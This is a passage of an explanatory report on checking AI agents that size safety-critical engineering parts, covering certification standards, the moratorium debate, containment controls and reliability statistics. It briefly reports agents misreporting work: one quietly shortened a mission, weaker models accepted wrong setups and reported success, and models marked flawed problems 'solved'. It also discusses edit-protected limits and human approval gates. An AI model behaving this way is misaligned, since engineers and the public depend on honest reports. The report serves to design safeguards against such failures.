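The classification works only for the malfunctions that the user thought of. A conventional program has a limited set of functions to review, but an agent can fail differently from one run to the next, for example by omitting a load case or editing a limit. The safest basis for a level 1 rating is therefore a check that covers the whole result, however an error arose. ISO 26262 also accepts a record of successful past use as evidence, but only for the version that was used.

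### The credibility of a calculation

NASA developed its standard for models and simulations after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. During that flight, engineers used a model to assess the damage from a piece of foam, but the model's test data came from pieces hundreds of times smaller. The current edition, *NASA-STD-7009B* (2024), is about whether a decision-maker has good reason to believe a particular result.

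The standard relates the consequences of a decision to how much the model's result influences it. A simulation has a great deal of influence when it is the only evidence, but little when the designer also has three measured values that agree with it. This refines the first question of the procedure. For example, an agent's estimate of a wing's lift needs less proof when the team also has wind-tunnel data.

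NASA's credibility scale rates several factors separately, including verification (whether the program solves its equations correctly), validation (whether the equations match reality) and input pedigree (where the inputs came from and how good they are). Separate ratings suit agents well, since a good solver can make a result look sound even when an input is bad. The hot tank calculation would score well on verification and badly on input pedigree, and averaging the two would hide the problem.

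The standard assumes that the model being rated is stable, but an agent can assemble a new calculation on each run, using a different formula or a different source for the same input. The solver's record of successful use is then little evidence about the calculation the agent has assembled. A team can still apply the scale if it rates the saved calculation, including its files and inputs, instead of the agent.

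### What aviation regulators have said

Aviation authorities have written far more about AI installed in aircraft than about AI used to design them. Installed AI has to work during every flight, and the crew may have seconds to respond to a mistake. A design agent's mistake reaches the aircraft only through a drawing or a report, so people have time to find it, but any mistake they miss goes into every aircraft built to that design.

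Authorities can add requirements to a particular certification project when an aircraft carries AI. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* includes EASA's reasoning in one such case, that the existing rules for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover whether people can understand the system's outputs. This reasoning applies to airborne equipment and does not subject a desk tool to the same condition.

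EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 (2024) covers machine learning in safety-related systems at two levels: AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. It leaves generative AI based on large language models for later issues. Its examples for aircraft design and operations, none of which sizes an aircraft, are a landing guidance system, a radio-frequency adviser for pilots, an automatic taxiing system and a virtual assistant for the crew.

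The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed in November 2025. It would set general specifications for trustworthy AI, including how developers assure it and how people work with it. It covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and generative AI will follow later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general specifications to individual fields of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* still described it as a future step, and EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal.

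This EASA rulemaking may eventually affect design companies. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list holders of design organisation approvals among those affected and the initial airworthiness regulation among the rules to amend. They do not specify whether the amended rules will cover the AI that companies use to design aircraft or only the AI they install in them.

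In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a non-binding draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and knowledge) and highly automated systems. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that the draft also covers large language models and allows off-the-shelf models only under strict limits on how critical their function may be.

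EASA treats tools as a separate line of work. Waller's 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows "AI-based tools" alongside the rulemaking and the concept paper. EASA (2026) addresses them most directly in a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. It proposes that tools used by approved organisations may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

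This is close to the logic of DO-330 and ISO 26262, and it fits all three sizing tasks. However, it comes from a discussion paper rather than a rule, and the paper does not define full and independent verification. Having a reviewer read an agent's summary and sign it would be unlikely to count as such verification. EASA warns in the same paper that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

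The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and planned work but gives no criteria for approving a sizing agent. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. A language model with a fixed version is learned AI in this sense, but a vendor's update replaces it with a different model. US certification rules require the applicant to show that a design complies, whichever tools the applicant used.

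More specific standards are on the way. According to a June 2026 presentation by ELISA (2026), a Linux Foundation project on software for safety-critical systems, the draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard for AI in aeronautical products, was due at the end of 2026. Some developers of desk tools are acting before these standards are published. For example, *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) describes a language-model system for certification documents designed around EASA's trustworthiness demands.

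### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as recruitment. An agent that helps an engineer choose a wing area is normally neither, because it isn't part of the finished aircraft. The European Commission's guidance on the high-risk category may clarify borderline cases once it is complete. The Commission invited comments on a draft until 23 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*.

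The Act regulates AI that does go into aircraft mainly through aviation law. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, put machinery on a similar route by taking it and its AI safety components out of the directly applicable high-risk rules (Ståhl and Romani, 2026, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*). The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. An engineer who uses an agent to size a crane can therefore expect little direct guidance from the Act on how to check the result.

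### The case for a moratorium and the reply

Some researchers would keep generative AI out of such work altogether for now. Cummings's 2025 position paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, is mainly about weapons but extends its proposed moratorium to every safety-critical system, which it defines as one that can directly or indirectly cause injury or death. The moratorium would last until developers can reliably predict hallucinations (fabricated outputs) and have realistic facilities for testing. The definition is so broad that the moratorium could cover sizing a pressure vessel or a bridge joint.

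Cummings argues that generative AI in a weapon is hard to manage because it is both dangerous and variable. Variation between runs is tolerable in a video game, and a dangerous system is manageable if its behaviour is predictable. Researchers do not agree on how to define, measure or prevent hallucinations, so an operator cannot tell when one will occur. Cummings considers human supervision a poor remedy because people who face many false outputs under time pressure become overloaded and start to accept whatever the system recommends.

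Cummings adds that generative AI has had little time to mature. Military drones spent about 30 years in development before their first deployment, while generative AI reached the market about six years after the research that began it, with no military testing phase. Self-driving cars are a warning because they have braked for objects that did not exist, and these false detections have caused roughly twice as many crashes as missed objects.

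Much of the evidence on language models is old. Cummings cites one study in which GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12 per cent of attempts, and another that found a 28.6 per cent hallucination rate in scientific writing. Current models are far better, but even the best one in the mechanism tests by Gerstmayr and colleagues produced some simulations that ran normally but were wrong. Lower error rates weaken the argument but don't address its main point, that nobody can predict individual errors.

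The point about supervision is weaker for sizing than for weapons. An engineer can spend a day checking a wall thickness, look up the material's strength and repeat the calculation, which a weapon operator cannot do. That advantage disappears if the company uses agents to produce eight times as many calculations but keeps the same number of reviewers.

Predictability is also a stricter requirement than engineering sets for people. Nobody could have predicted which joint FIGG's engineers would get wrong on the Florida bridge. Engineering handles unpredictable human error with independent checks, and the check on that bridge left out the joint. A total ban would also exclude agents from work that only adds a warning, such as comparing the sliding forces in FIGG's different models. If the engineers still do their full review, an agent that misses the discrepancy leaves them no worse off. Cummings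 does acknowledge a drawback of restriction, since developers discover some failures only through real-world use.

Pradas Gómez and colleagues take the opposing position. They expect resistance to agents in certification work, but argue that companies should judge an agent by how well it performs the task, not by whether it behaves deterministically. In their view, an agent's occasional errors and its flexibility have the same source. An agent can read a new name and adapt when a supplier renames a node, a change that would break a script. They also cite John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 that redundancy can make a reliable system out of unreliable components.

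Their own test supports this for one task. The agent handled the four changes in the engine load data correctly in all ten runs, but ten passes are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Every run also used the same scenario, in which the agent had a written company procedure to follow and no geometry to design. One of the researchers works for GKN Aerospace, where the trial took place, though the team has published the test so that others can repeat it.

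A sizing task may differ from the tested cases in the respect that causes the error, such as an unusual operating temperature. Good performance on 100 cold tanks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will size a hot one correctly. Von Neumann's argument for redundancy has a similar limit, because redundancy helps only if the components do not all fail together. If three copies of an agent all use the room-temperature strength for a hot tank, they will outvote an engineer who looked up the right value.

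The two positions are closer in practice than their conclusions suggest. Cummings wants a new science of testing and certification for these systems, while Pradas Gómez and colleagues want engineers to remain accountable and existing quality checks to stay in place. They differ on whether a team must be able to predict an agent's errors before using it. For sizing, detecting the errors before anyone builds from them is enough, provided the detection is independent. That favours relying on measured performance for concept comparisons, where a mistake does little harm and later work exposes most of the errors that matter, and it favours Cummings's position for any wall thickness that would go straight from the agent to the factory.

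A good test record is not enough proof for the tank wall. Suppose an agent sizes 200 critical walls a year and is right 99 per cent of the time, which a company could demonstrate with about 300 passes in a row. On average, two walls a year will be wrong. An independent check that catches nine in ten errors would reduce this to one wrong wall every five years, and that wall would still have to pass a pressure test that reproduces the hot condition.

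## Setting up the agent's work so that errors are contained

An independent check works best as the last of several barriers. A team can set up the earlier ones by controlling which programs do the calculations, where the inputs come from and what the agent is allowed to change. Each control leaves gaps, and the team has to know them to decide what people should still review.

### Calculations in tested programs

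In the basic arrangement, the agent decides which calculation to run and a deterministic tool runs it. García Alarcia and Golkar (2024), in *A computation engine for numerical system requirements generation*, tried an early version of this for spacecraft. They wrote functions for quantities such as orbital period and solar-array power, tested each function separately, and let a language model call them. On almost all of 15 design questions, GPT-3.5 with these functions came closer to the known answer than the stronger GPT-4o without them.

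Both models are long obsolete, but the exceptions are still instructive. These questions required the model to combine values stored in the program with values from earlier messages. Testing the functions further would not have helped, because the difficulty was in collecting the inputs.

Tested programs prevent arithmetic slips and made-up results, but they will accurately analyse the wrong structure if an agent gives them one. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents set up the wrong structure. Nine language models each attempted 50 structural analysis tasks three times, using established solvers. With only general instructions, the agents produced a structural model in 87 per cent of runs, but it matched the reference structure in 25 per cent.

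The full system adds guidance for each type of structure and more validation of each file. With these additions, the share of matching models rose to 84 per cent, and the share of runs that passed every check rose from 22 to 83 per cent. Several things changed at once, so the comparison does not show which helped most.

A reported success rate may measure only whether the software ran. *Engineering.ai* reports 100 per cent success for more than 400 wing configurations, meaning that no mesh failed, every solver run converged and nobody had to step in. Those results do not show that the calculated forces were correct.

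### Units, sources and conditions

If each input carries its unit, a tool that takes a force in newtons can reject a pressure in pascals. This check would have stopped the load error in EngiWorld. It fails if the agent reads a file without units and attaches the wrong unit, because the input is then well-formed but incorrect.

The record for each number needs the conditions under which the value holds, as well as its source. A source lets a reviewer trace the number, but the wrong strength for the hot titanium tank would have come with a good source. If the record lists 880 MPa as the strength at 20 °C and the tank's operating temperature as 400 °C, a simple program can flag the mismatch, though somebody still has to enter the operating temperature and write the check.

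Sources can also be circular. *RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that designs small rocket thrust chambers and searches a database of earlier designs for precedents. One search returned the same design the agent was working on, and the agent did not accept it as independent evidence.

Another result was a genuine earlier design, with a recommended mixture ratio (kilograms of oxidiser burned per kilogram of fuel) of 1.65. The agent used that design's cooling geometry as a starting point for its search, but new calculations gave a ratio of 1.09. The old ratio was well sourced, but it was for a different engine, so copying it would have been a mistake.

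### One shared record

An agent's context window can hold several values for the same quantity. One of García Alarcia and Golkar's test questions gives the satellite's mass as 12 kg, while the expected answer to a later question about its total mass is 5.91 kg, the combined mass of the components entered by then. Both figures are reasonable for their purpose, but the agent could use either in a later calculation that needs "the mass".

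A shared record solves this by holding one accepted value for each quantity, which every tool must read. In StructureClaw, later steps have to use the recorded structural model instead of rebuilding it from the conversation. RocketAgent's record links the requirements, parameters, files, evidence and decisions. He and colleagues write its update rule as:

Sₖ₊₁ = C[T(Sₖ)]

Sₖ is the accepted design after step k, T is the task that proposes a change, and C is the checks and any approval the change needs. If a check fails, the accepted design does not change. The failed attempt goes into a separate log, where engineers can study it but no later calculation will use it by mistake.

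The record keeps teams from working with different values. But once an error, such as the room-temperature strength, is accepted into it, every team uses the same wrong value, and a search for conflicting values will not find it.

### Marking dependent results as out of date

The record can also store which inputs each result used. When the tank's design pressure rises from 3 to 3.5 MPa, a program follows these links and marks the wall thickness, the tank's mass and the relief-valve setting as out of date. The team then has to redo only those results. A second check, before each solver runs, blocks outdated input files.

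He et al. tested both mechanisms on a frozen copy of a rocket design. They wrote down the results they expected, then made each of three changes with the revision checks on and again with them off.

| Change | With revision checks | Without revision checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture ratio raised from 1.09 to 1.095 | 24 items in 11 stages marked out of date | No items newly marked |
| Metal stiffness changed in the structural analysis only | 5 items in 4 stages marked out of date | No items newly marked |
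| Outdated geometry file sent to the structural solver | Blocked | Accepted |

Without the revision checks, the software still confirmed that the geometry file existed and was undamaged. An outdated file passes both tests, so the solver also needs to check which version is current.

These trials were closer to a software test than to an experiment on agents, because no language model took part and each run stopped before a solver started. They show that the program follows the links in the record, but not that the record contains every link that matters.

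The main weakness of this method is that links can be missing. Such a record would have shown Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS as out of date once the movement limit rose, but only if it had linked the rating to the limit. Like change control, the method also misses values that were wrong from the start.

### Limits the agent cannot edit

An agent that has to reach a safety factor of 1.5 should be able to change the wall thickness but not the required factor, the load cases or the material data. The surest way to enforce this is to keep the last three in files that the agent does not have permission to edit.

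In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) used a strict version of this separation. They asked GPT-6 Astra to reduce the strain in a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that a balloon expands inside an artery. The agent could set about 1,650 values describing the stent's shape, but it never operated the solver. A separate program built, simulated and scored each design against fixed limits on the stent's inner width, its shortening and its metal volume.

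The agent lowered the measure of strain by 32 per cent within 15 simulations, and it could not have done so by relaxing a limit. People still wrote the simulation set-up because, according to Starostina and colleagues, weaker models accept a wrong set-up and report success.

Fixed limits do not prevent a search from exploiting a simplified simulation. An earlier stent design scored 25 per cent better than the original in the model used for the search. An independent, more detailed model of the whole deployment, which the agent never saw, showed a smaller improvement, with strain 14 per cent lower. Fixed limits also do not help if a person sets one wrongly or leaves one out, as with the solar panels that floated in mid-air.

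RocketAgent's protection is less strict. People must authorise any change to a safety limit, but the agent can edit code and configuration files. If a limit is stored in a file the agent can edit, the rule depends on the agent's compliance.

### Approval for consequential changes

Some actions are legitimate but too important to leave to the agent. In RocketAgent, a person must approve changes to requirements, accepted models and safety limits, as well as resource-intensive simulations and the final choice of design. Requiring approval stops an agent from quietly replacing a hard problem with an easier one, as AeroEval did when it shortened the mission.

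An engineer can also approve a change in advance, subject to conditions. This avoids delays during a run and reduces the number of requests, which matters because people tire of approving things. But an approval covers only what the engineer examined. For example, an engineer who approves a new mixture ratio has not checked the wall strength used in the cooling calculation that follows.

### New loads for a jet engine part

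Pradas Gómez and colleagues, from Chalmers University of Technology and GKN Aerospace, tried much of this arrangement on an industrial task, using an approach they call DUCTILE. GKN analyses the strength of a turbine rear structure, a fixed frame at the back of a jet engine, using loads from the engine manufacturer, which models the whole engine. A neighbouring component had changed, so GKN had to check the same geometry against new loads.

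The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It read the task description and the company's written procedure, inspected the files, and wrote a script that called GKN's load-processing program. The loads had a new file format, new node names, different units and a 4 per cent correction to some forces.

The units and the correction could have caused silent errors. If a script reads 1,000 pounds-force as 1,000 newtons, the load is too small by a factor of about 4.4. The correction applied only to forces along one axis. The engine manufacturer had provided it separately from the load file, and the agent found it in the task description. If it had been only in an email that the agent could not open, the agent would have missed it, however carefully it checked the load file.

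Two GKN engineers did the task with the agent and supervised it very differently. The first already knew how to work with agents and asked for a plan. Pradas Gómez and colleagues report that the agent found all four differences while reading and wrote a seven-step plan that addressed each one. The engineer approved the plan, let the agent finish, and then inspected the script and output files.

The second engineer had not worked this way before and asked for one step at a time. The agent read the inputs, then processed a single load case, and the engineer looked at each result before requesting the next step. Both engineers ended up with the same load files and summary table.

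The two styles give different chances to catch a mistake. If the agent had overlooked the 4 per cent correction, the first engineer could have noticed that it was missing from the plan, and the second could have caught it by comparing the forces in one load case before and after processing. The agent did not make this mistake, so the trial does not show which engineer would have found it. Two people are also too few to show which style is better at catching mistakes.

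The agent's flexibility may be a problem in safety-critical work, because an unexpected change in the data may mean something is wrong upstream. In a further test, Pradas Gómez and colleagues told the agent to stop if the inputs did not match the written procedure. It identified the same four differences, stopped before calling the load program and returned a summary for an engineer. Stopping is usually the better setting for a critical part, although it protects only against differences the agent notices.

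The agent completed its ten correct runs only after considerable preparation. During development, one agent fetched the wrong document because a tool's description was incorrect. Two company documents gave contradictory settings for the computing cluster. Smaller models made errors that went away when the team switched to larger ones. The written procedures left out steps that experienced engineers knew from practice, and the team had to add them.

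The result is good evidence that an agent can adapt to messy inputs when the procedure is complete and trusted programs do the calculations. It is weaker evidence about sizing, because the steps ran in sequence and the agent never had to reconsider an earlier decision because of a later result.

### A rocket chamber that could not be cooled

The RocketAgent study includes such a reversal. The task was to design a thrust chamber, the part of a rocket engine that burns the propellants and expands the gas through a nozzle. The chamber had to produce 500 N of thrust at sea level, burning liquid oxygen and kerosene at a chamber pressure of 1 MPa. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and specialised programs did the calculations.

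The first step was to choose the mixture ratio with the highest specific impulse, the thrust obtained for each unit of propellant weight burned per second. A higher specific impulse means that the engine needs less propellant:

propellant flow = F / (I × g)

F is the thrust, I the specific impulse in seconds, and g the acceleration due to gravity.

The chamber also has to withstand the heat of combustion, so its fuel cools the copper-alloy wall by flowing through channels in it before burning. The agent searched for a channel layout that satisfied every limit, including a wall temperature of at most 850 K, a safety factor of at least 1.5, and channels wide enough to manufacture. None of the 74 candidates at the best-performing mixture satisfied all the limits.

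When confirming the requirements, the engineer had authorised the agent to try mixtures with more fuel if the cooling search failed, as long as the chamber pressure stayed the same. Extra fuel makes the flame cooler and provides more coolant, but somewhat reduces performance. Eight of 70 candidates met all the limits at a mixture ratio of 1.09. The selected layout has 32 channels, a peak wall temperature of 725 K and a calculated safety factor of 1.80.

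The 74 failures show only that a limited search found no workable design. He and colleagues distinguish this from a proof that none exists, and an agent should do the same in its report. Otherwise a team may abandon a good concept because the search was too small.

The new mixture changed every later input. With a specific impulse of 180.2 seconds, the formula gives a total flow of 0.283 kg per second, of which 0.148 kg is oxygen and 0.135 kg is kerosene. Both the cooling and injector calculations had to use these figures.

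While inspecting the files during the same part of the run, the agent found that it had paired the temperatures from one calculation with the geometry of a different cooling candidate. The structural program had already returned a pass. The agent corrected the mismatch and repeated the calculation. The mistake affected an earlier candidate, not the final design.

The incident shows why a solver's pass is weak evidence by itself. A check for superseded files might also have missed the error, since both files could have been current. Preventing the error reliably requires attaching a design number to each temperature file in the record and having the solver reject two files whose numbers differ. The agent's own inspection caught the mistake this time, but one success doesn't show how often such an inspection would fail.

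The agent then prepared two versions of the chamber, one with four injectors (the nozzles that spray propellant into it) and one with five. Each version had to pass a fixed series of simulations, and its run would end at the first failure.

| | Requirement | Four injectors | Five injectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated thrust | Within 10% of 500 N | 471.63 N | 460.53 N |
| Typical variation in oxygen flow between injectors | At most 5% | 1.92% | 5.08% |
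| Largest deviation of one injector from the average | At most 5% | 3.11% | 6.51% |
| Strength of the top plate divided by its stress | At least 1.2 | 1.38 | Not calculated |

The system rejected the five-injector version because its oxygen flow was too uneven. Uneven flow makes the mixture vary across the chamber, which can create hot spots. Its simulation also had an imbalance of about 2.5 per cent between the mass flowing in and out, so the figures are less certain. The rejection depends mainly on the 6.51 per cent deviation, because the other deviation, 5.08 per cent, is barely over the limit.

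The accepted version's simulated thrust is 5.7 per cent below the main requirement of 500 N, but it passed because people had set the tolerance at 10 per cent. He et al. describe this as a consistency check for preliminary design. Reaching the full 500 N at the simulated efficiency would take about 6 per cent more propellant, so the team would have to repeat the cooling and injector calculations. If the tolerance is loose, a chamber that produces too little thrust can pass even when every control works as intended.

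People also chose the strength figures. The cooling check compares the wall stress with a fixed allowable of 120 MPa at every temperature. He et al. call this value conservative, and it may well be, but no part of the system tests it. The top plate's ratio of 1.38 uses the highest stress along one chosen line through the plate, so it excludes stress peaks elsewhere.

Nobody has built or fired the chamber, and only a test firing could show whether it works. The simulations do not cover ignition, combustion stability, repeated firing or manufacturing defects. They show how evenly the oxygen divides between the injectors, but not how evenly the fuel does. The case is also a single design from one long working session, in which the researchers made further decisions after the first report. It shows that an agent can carry a design through a failed search and a change of operating point while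 keeping most of the design's inputs consistent, but it provides no failure rate.

### When a surrogate model is overconfident

The injector search used a surrogate fitted to 549 simulations of water flowing through injectors. The surrogate predicts the spray angle and the pressure lost on the fuel and oxygen sides, with a standard deviation (σ) for each prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve and σ is right, about 95 per cent of the true values lie within 2σ of their predictions.

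He and colleagues tested this by simulating 140 designs that the search had selected.

| Share of simulated results | If σ were right | Spray angle | Oxygen pressure drop | Fuel pressure drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one σ | 68% | 50.7% | 64.3% | 92.9% |
| Within two σ | 95% | 80.7% | 93.6% | 100% |

For the spray angle, 27 of the 140 results fell outside the two-sigma range, when about six should have. The surrogate's range was too narrow for the angle and too wide for the fuel pressure. An engineer who checked only the fuel pressure would have had no reason to doubt the other two ranges.

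Overconfidence matters for safety because designers use σ to set margins. Suppose a rule requires the predicted value to stay two σ below a maximum. With an accurate σ, about one design in 44 would exceed the maximum. With this surrogate, probably well over one in ten would, because the simulated angles tended to be wider than predicted, yet the agent would report the same two-σ margin.

RocketAgent applied a rule of this kind to the pressure drop across the injectors, which helps keep pressure swings in the chamber from disturbing the propellant flow. The predicted drop minus two σ had to exceed 200 kPa. The five-injector version passed on the oxygen side with 203.4 kPa. Across the 140 test designs, the simulated oxygen pressure drops averaged slightly lower than predicted, which is the unsafe direction for a minimum. He and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as calibrated confidence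 limits.

Part of the problem is that the search tends to select designs whose errors make them look good. The average error in the spray angle was 3.7 degrees on 118 designs held back from training, but 5.9 degrees on the 140 selected designs. The error in the fuel pressure drop, however, fell by more than half. A team therefore has to test each predicted quantity separately on designs that the search has chosen, then widen any range that is too narrow. The range for the spray angle would need to be roughly 50% wider.

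It is safer to let the surrogate choose candidates but not approve them. RocketAgent does this by simulating each version's injectors separately and requiring the surrogate's prediction to agree with the simulation within 5 per cent. For the four-injector version, the predicted and simulated spray angles differed by 3.5 per cent, averaged over ten moments in the simulation. The software had flagged the angle as ambiguous at three of those moments. Excluding them raises the difference to about 5.1 per cent, which would have failed the check and left no version to build.

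He and colleagues based the decision on all ten moments and reported the other figure as a sensitivity test. The choice does not affect the injector, because this limit concerns how well two calculations agree. But the same choice could decide whether a stress or temperature passes. The team should therefore set the rule for excluding data before the simulation runs and keep it, like the limits, where the agent cannot edit it.

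## Testing how often the agent is right

A team measures how often an agent sizes parts correctly by giving it problems with known answers and counting the correct ones. The result is useful only if the problems resemble the team's own work, so a good score on a public benchmark is weak evidence that the agent will size a particular company's tanks or wings correctly. Pradas Gómez and colleagues expect a company's own test set to grow to hundreds of cases. For each case, experts write down what the agent is given (instructions, request, tools and documents), which results are acceptable, and how to grade them.

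### Choosing the cases

A test set for sizing needs several kinds of case. These examples use the titanium tank and the mass equation from earlier.

| Kind of case | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Past design | A tank from a finished project | The wall thickness an expert has confirmed |
| Changed condition | The same tank at 400 °C instead of room temperature | 3.63 mm instead of 2.56 mm |
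| Changed form only | A pressure of 435 psi instead of 3 MPa | Still 3.63 mm |
| Missing data | No operating temperature | A question or a labelled assumption |
| Impossible requirement | Fuel and empty fractions that add up to 1.02 | A statement that no aircraft can meet it |

An expert has to recalculate the right answer to a sizing problem from the requirements, because the dimension on an old drawing may have been chosen for other reasons. A tank may have a 4 mm wall because the factory had 4 mm sheet in stock.

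Altered cases matter because an agent that solves the plain version of a task may fail an altered one. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the five best models solved 92.9 per cent of tasks in their plain form, but only 46.3 per cent once the researchers added complications to the agent's surroundings.

Giving an agent impossible requirements tests whether it will refuse. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other had a single changed value or assumption that made it impossible. In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not hold it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downwards.

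Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still marked the original as "solved". An engineer reading the whole reply would see the warning, but a program that read only the status would pass the number on. The test therefore has to grade the status as well as the explanation.

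The valid problems are needed because an agent that rejected everything would get full marks on the flawed ones. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 flawed problems, but also 14 of the 30 valid ones. Yang and Wang did not let the models use tools, so the results may differ for an agent with a solver.

### Scoring unconservative errors separately

Experts should set the tolerances before the first run, when nobody knows which value would let the agent pass. The right tolerance depends on the decision being made. Momeni and colleagues accepted designs within 5 per cent of their performance targets, while Yang and Wang allowed about 1 per cent on standard mechanics problems. Yang and Wang also dropped problems from their harder set if the wording could be read a second way that changed the answer by more than a third of the tolerance.

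A tolerance alone treats a wall that is too thin like one that is too thick. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, a study of agents that design building structures, keep the direction of the error by giving each code limit a signed margin. For an upper limit, such as a maximum stress, it is:

margin = (limit − calculated value) / limit

A negative margin means that the design breaks the limit. The hot tank has an allowable stress of 413 MPa. If an agent wrongly returns a 2.56 mm wall, the stress is 587 MPa and the margin is −42 per cent, which is dangerous. If it wrongly returns a 4.24 mm wall, the stress is 354 MPa and the margin is +14 per cent, so the error is not dangerous.

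Two agents that each size 96 of 100 tanks correctly have the same pass rate, even if one makes the remaining four walls too thick and the other makes them too thin. The team should therefore also report the share of unconservative errors, such as walls that are too thin, and the worst shortfall, and should count the extra mass from conservative errors separately. An average error isn't enough, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

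An expert has to mark which direction of error is unsafe for each output, because that depends on how the team will use the number. At the Florida bridge's joint, for example, a high estimate of the weight was safe in one part of the calculation and a low estimate was safe in another.

### Checking the answers and the grader

A test set can contain wrong answers too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. To guard against such errors, Yang and Wang solved every problem with two independent methods, which had to agree to one part in a million.

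The grader also needs testing. Zheng and colleagues planted ten kinds of fault in their 232 reference drawings to see whether the scoring program would penalise them. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on office work among simulated colleagues, required each task's checks to pass a correct run and fail about seven deliberately wrong ones. For the hot tank, an obvious fault to plant is a wall sized with the material's room-temperature strength.

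A program should grade any answer that is a number. Jiang and colleagues replaced their physics engine with a language model that was given the design and the code limits but no simulation results, and 58 per cent of the designs it accepted broke the limits. With a different, stronger model, the figure was 57 per cent.

Models grade answers better when they have detailed criteria. In *EngiBench* (2025), a model using a scoring guide gave engineering answers average scores close to those given by people. But averages can agree even when the model misses individual errors, and a second model may miss them too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of model grader shared mistakes.

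### What a series of passes proves

An agent can give different answers to the same request, so one correct run is weak evidence that it is reliable. A stricter measure is pass^k, which counts a task as passed only if the agent does it correctly in all k independent runs. If the agent's true success rate on a task is p, the probability that it passes is pᵏ.

To find out what the passes prove, the team looks for success rates so low that the result would be surprising. At 95 per cent confidence, it rules out any rate that would produce k passes less than 5 per cent of the time. The lowest rate it cannot rule out satisfies pᵏ = 0.05, which gives:

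lower limit = 0.05^(1/k)

For ten passes, the limit is 0.05^(1/10), or 0.74. An agent with a true success rate below 74 per cent would pass all ten runs less than one time in 20.

| Passes without a failure | Lower limit for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Each extra nine in the success rate therefore takes about ten times as many runs. A test that allows one failure also needs more runs, 46 to show 90 per cent and 473 to show 99 per cent.

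The team has to fix the number of runs in advance and count them all. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time has only a 3 per cent chance of getting every run right in a ten-run test. If the team repeats the test 25 times and reports the best result, the chance of reporting a perfect score rises to about 51 per cent.

The team can apply the same formula to unconservative errors alone. If the agent makes none in 299 independent, representative cases, the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it makes them less than about 1 per cent of the time, even if some of its designs were too heavy.

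### The comparison with material strengths

Engineers already use limits of this kind for materials, because test pieces of the same alloy break at different loads. At least 99 per cent of pieces should reach the A-basis strength, and at least 90 per cent the B-basis strength, both with 95 per cent confidence. Pradas Gómez and colleagues apply these levels to agents, so 299 straight passes correspond to A-basis and 29 to B-basis.

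Their own ten passes on the GKN load-processing task are too few to meet that B-basis standard. They recommend 3 runs during development and at least 10 before deployment, with more for critical tasks or more autonomous agents. They accept fewer runs than the material standards imply because people still check the output, so the ten passes support using the agent under supervision.

Even with 299 passes, the comparison makes the agent look more reliable than it is. A piece of metal that falls below its A-basis strength is usually only slightly weaker, and the safety factor gives some protection. A failed agent run can be wrong by any amount, and can return a wall half as thick as it should be. Materials engineers also test pieces made the same way as the finished parts, whereas Pradas Gómez and colleagues repeated a single case.

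A program graded the final loads against a reference, and a language model checked whether the agent's script handled all four changes in the data. That language model was Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as the agent, but an expert reviewed all ten of its verdicts and agreed with them. The reference came from the first engineer's session with the agent, which an expert had checked independently. If the expert had missed an error in that session, runs that repeated the error would have passed.

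### Repeated runs and shared blind spots

Repeating one case measures how consistently the agent handles that case. A thousand correct answers on one cold tank give a lower limit of 99.7 per cent on its success rate, even if the agent gets every hot tank wrong. To estimate how often the agent is right across the company's work, the team needs many different cases, chosen to represent that work.

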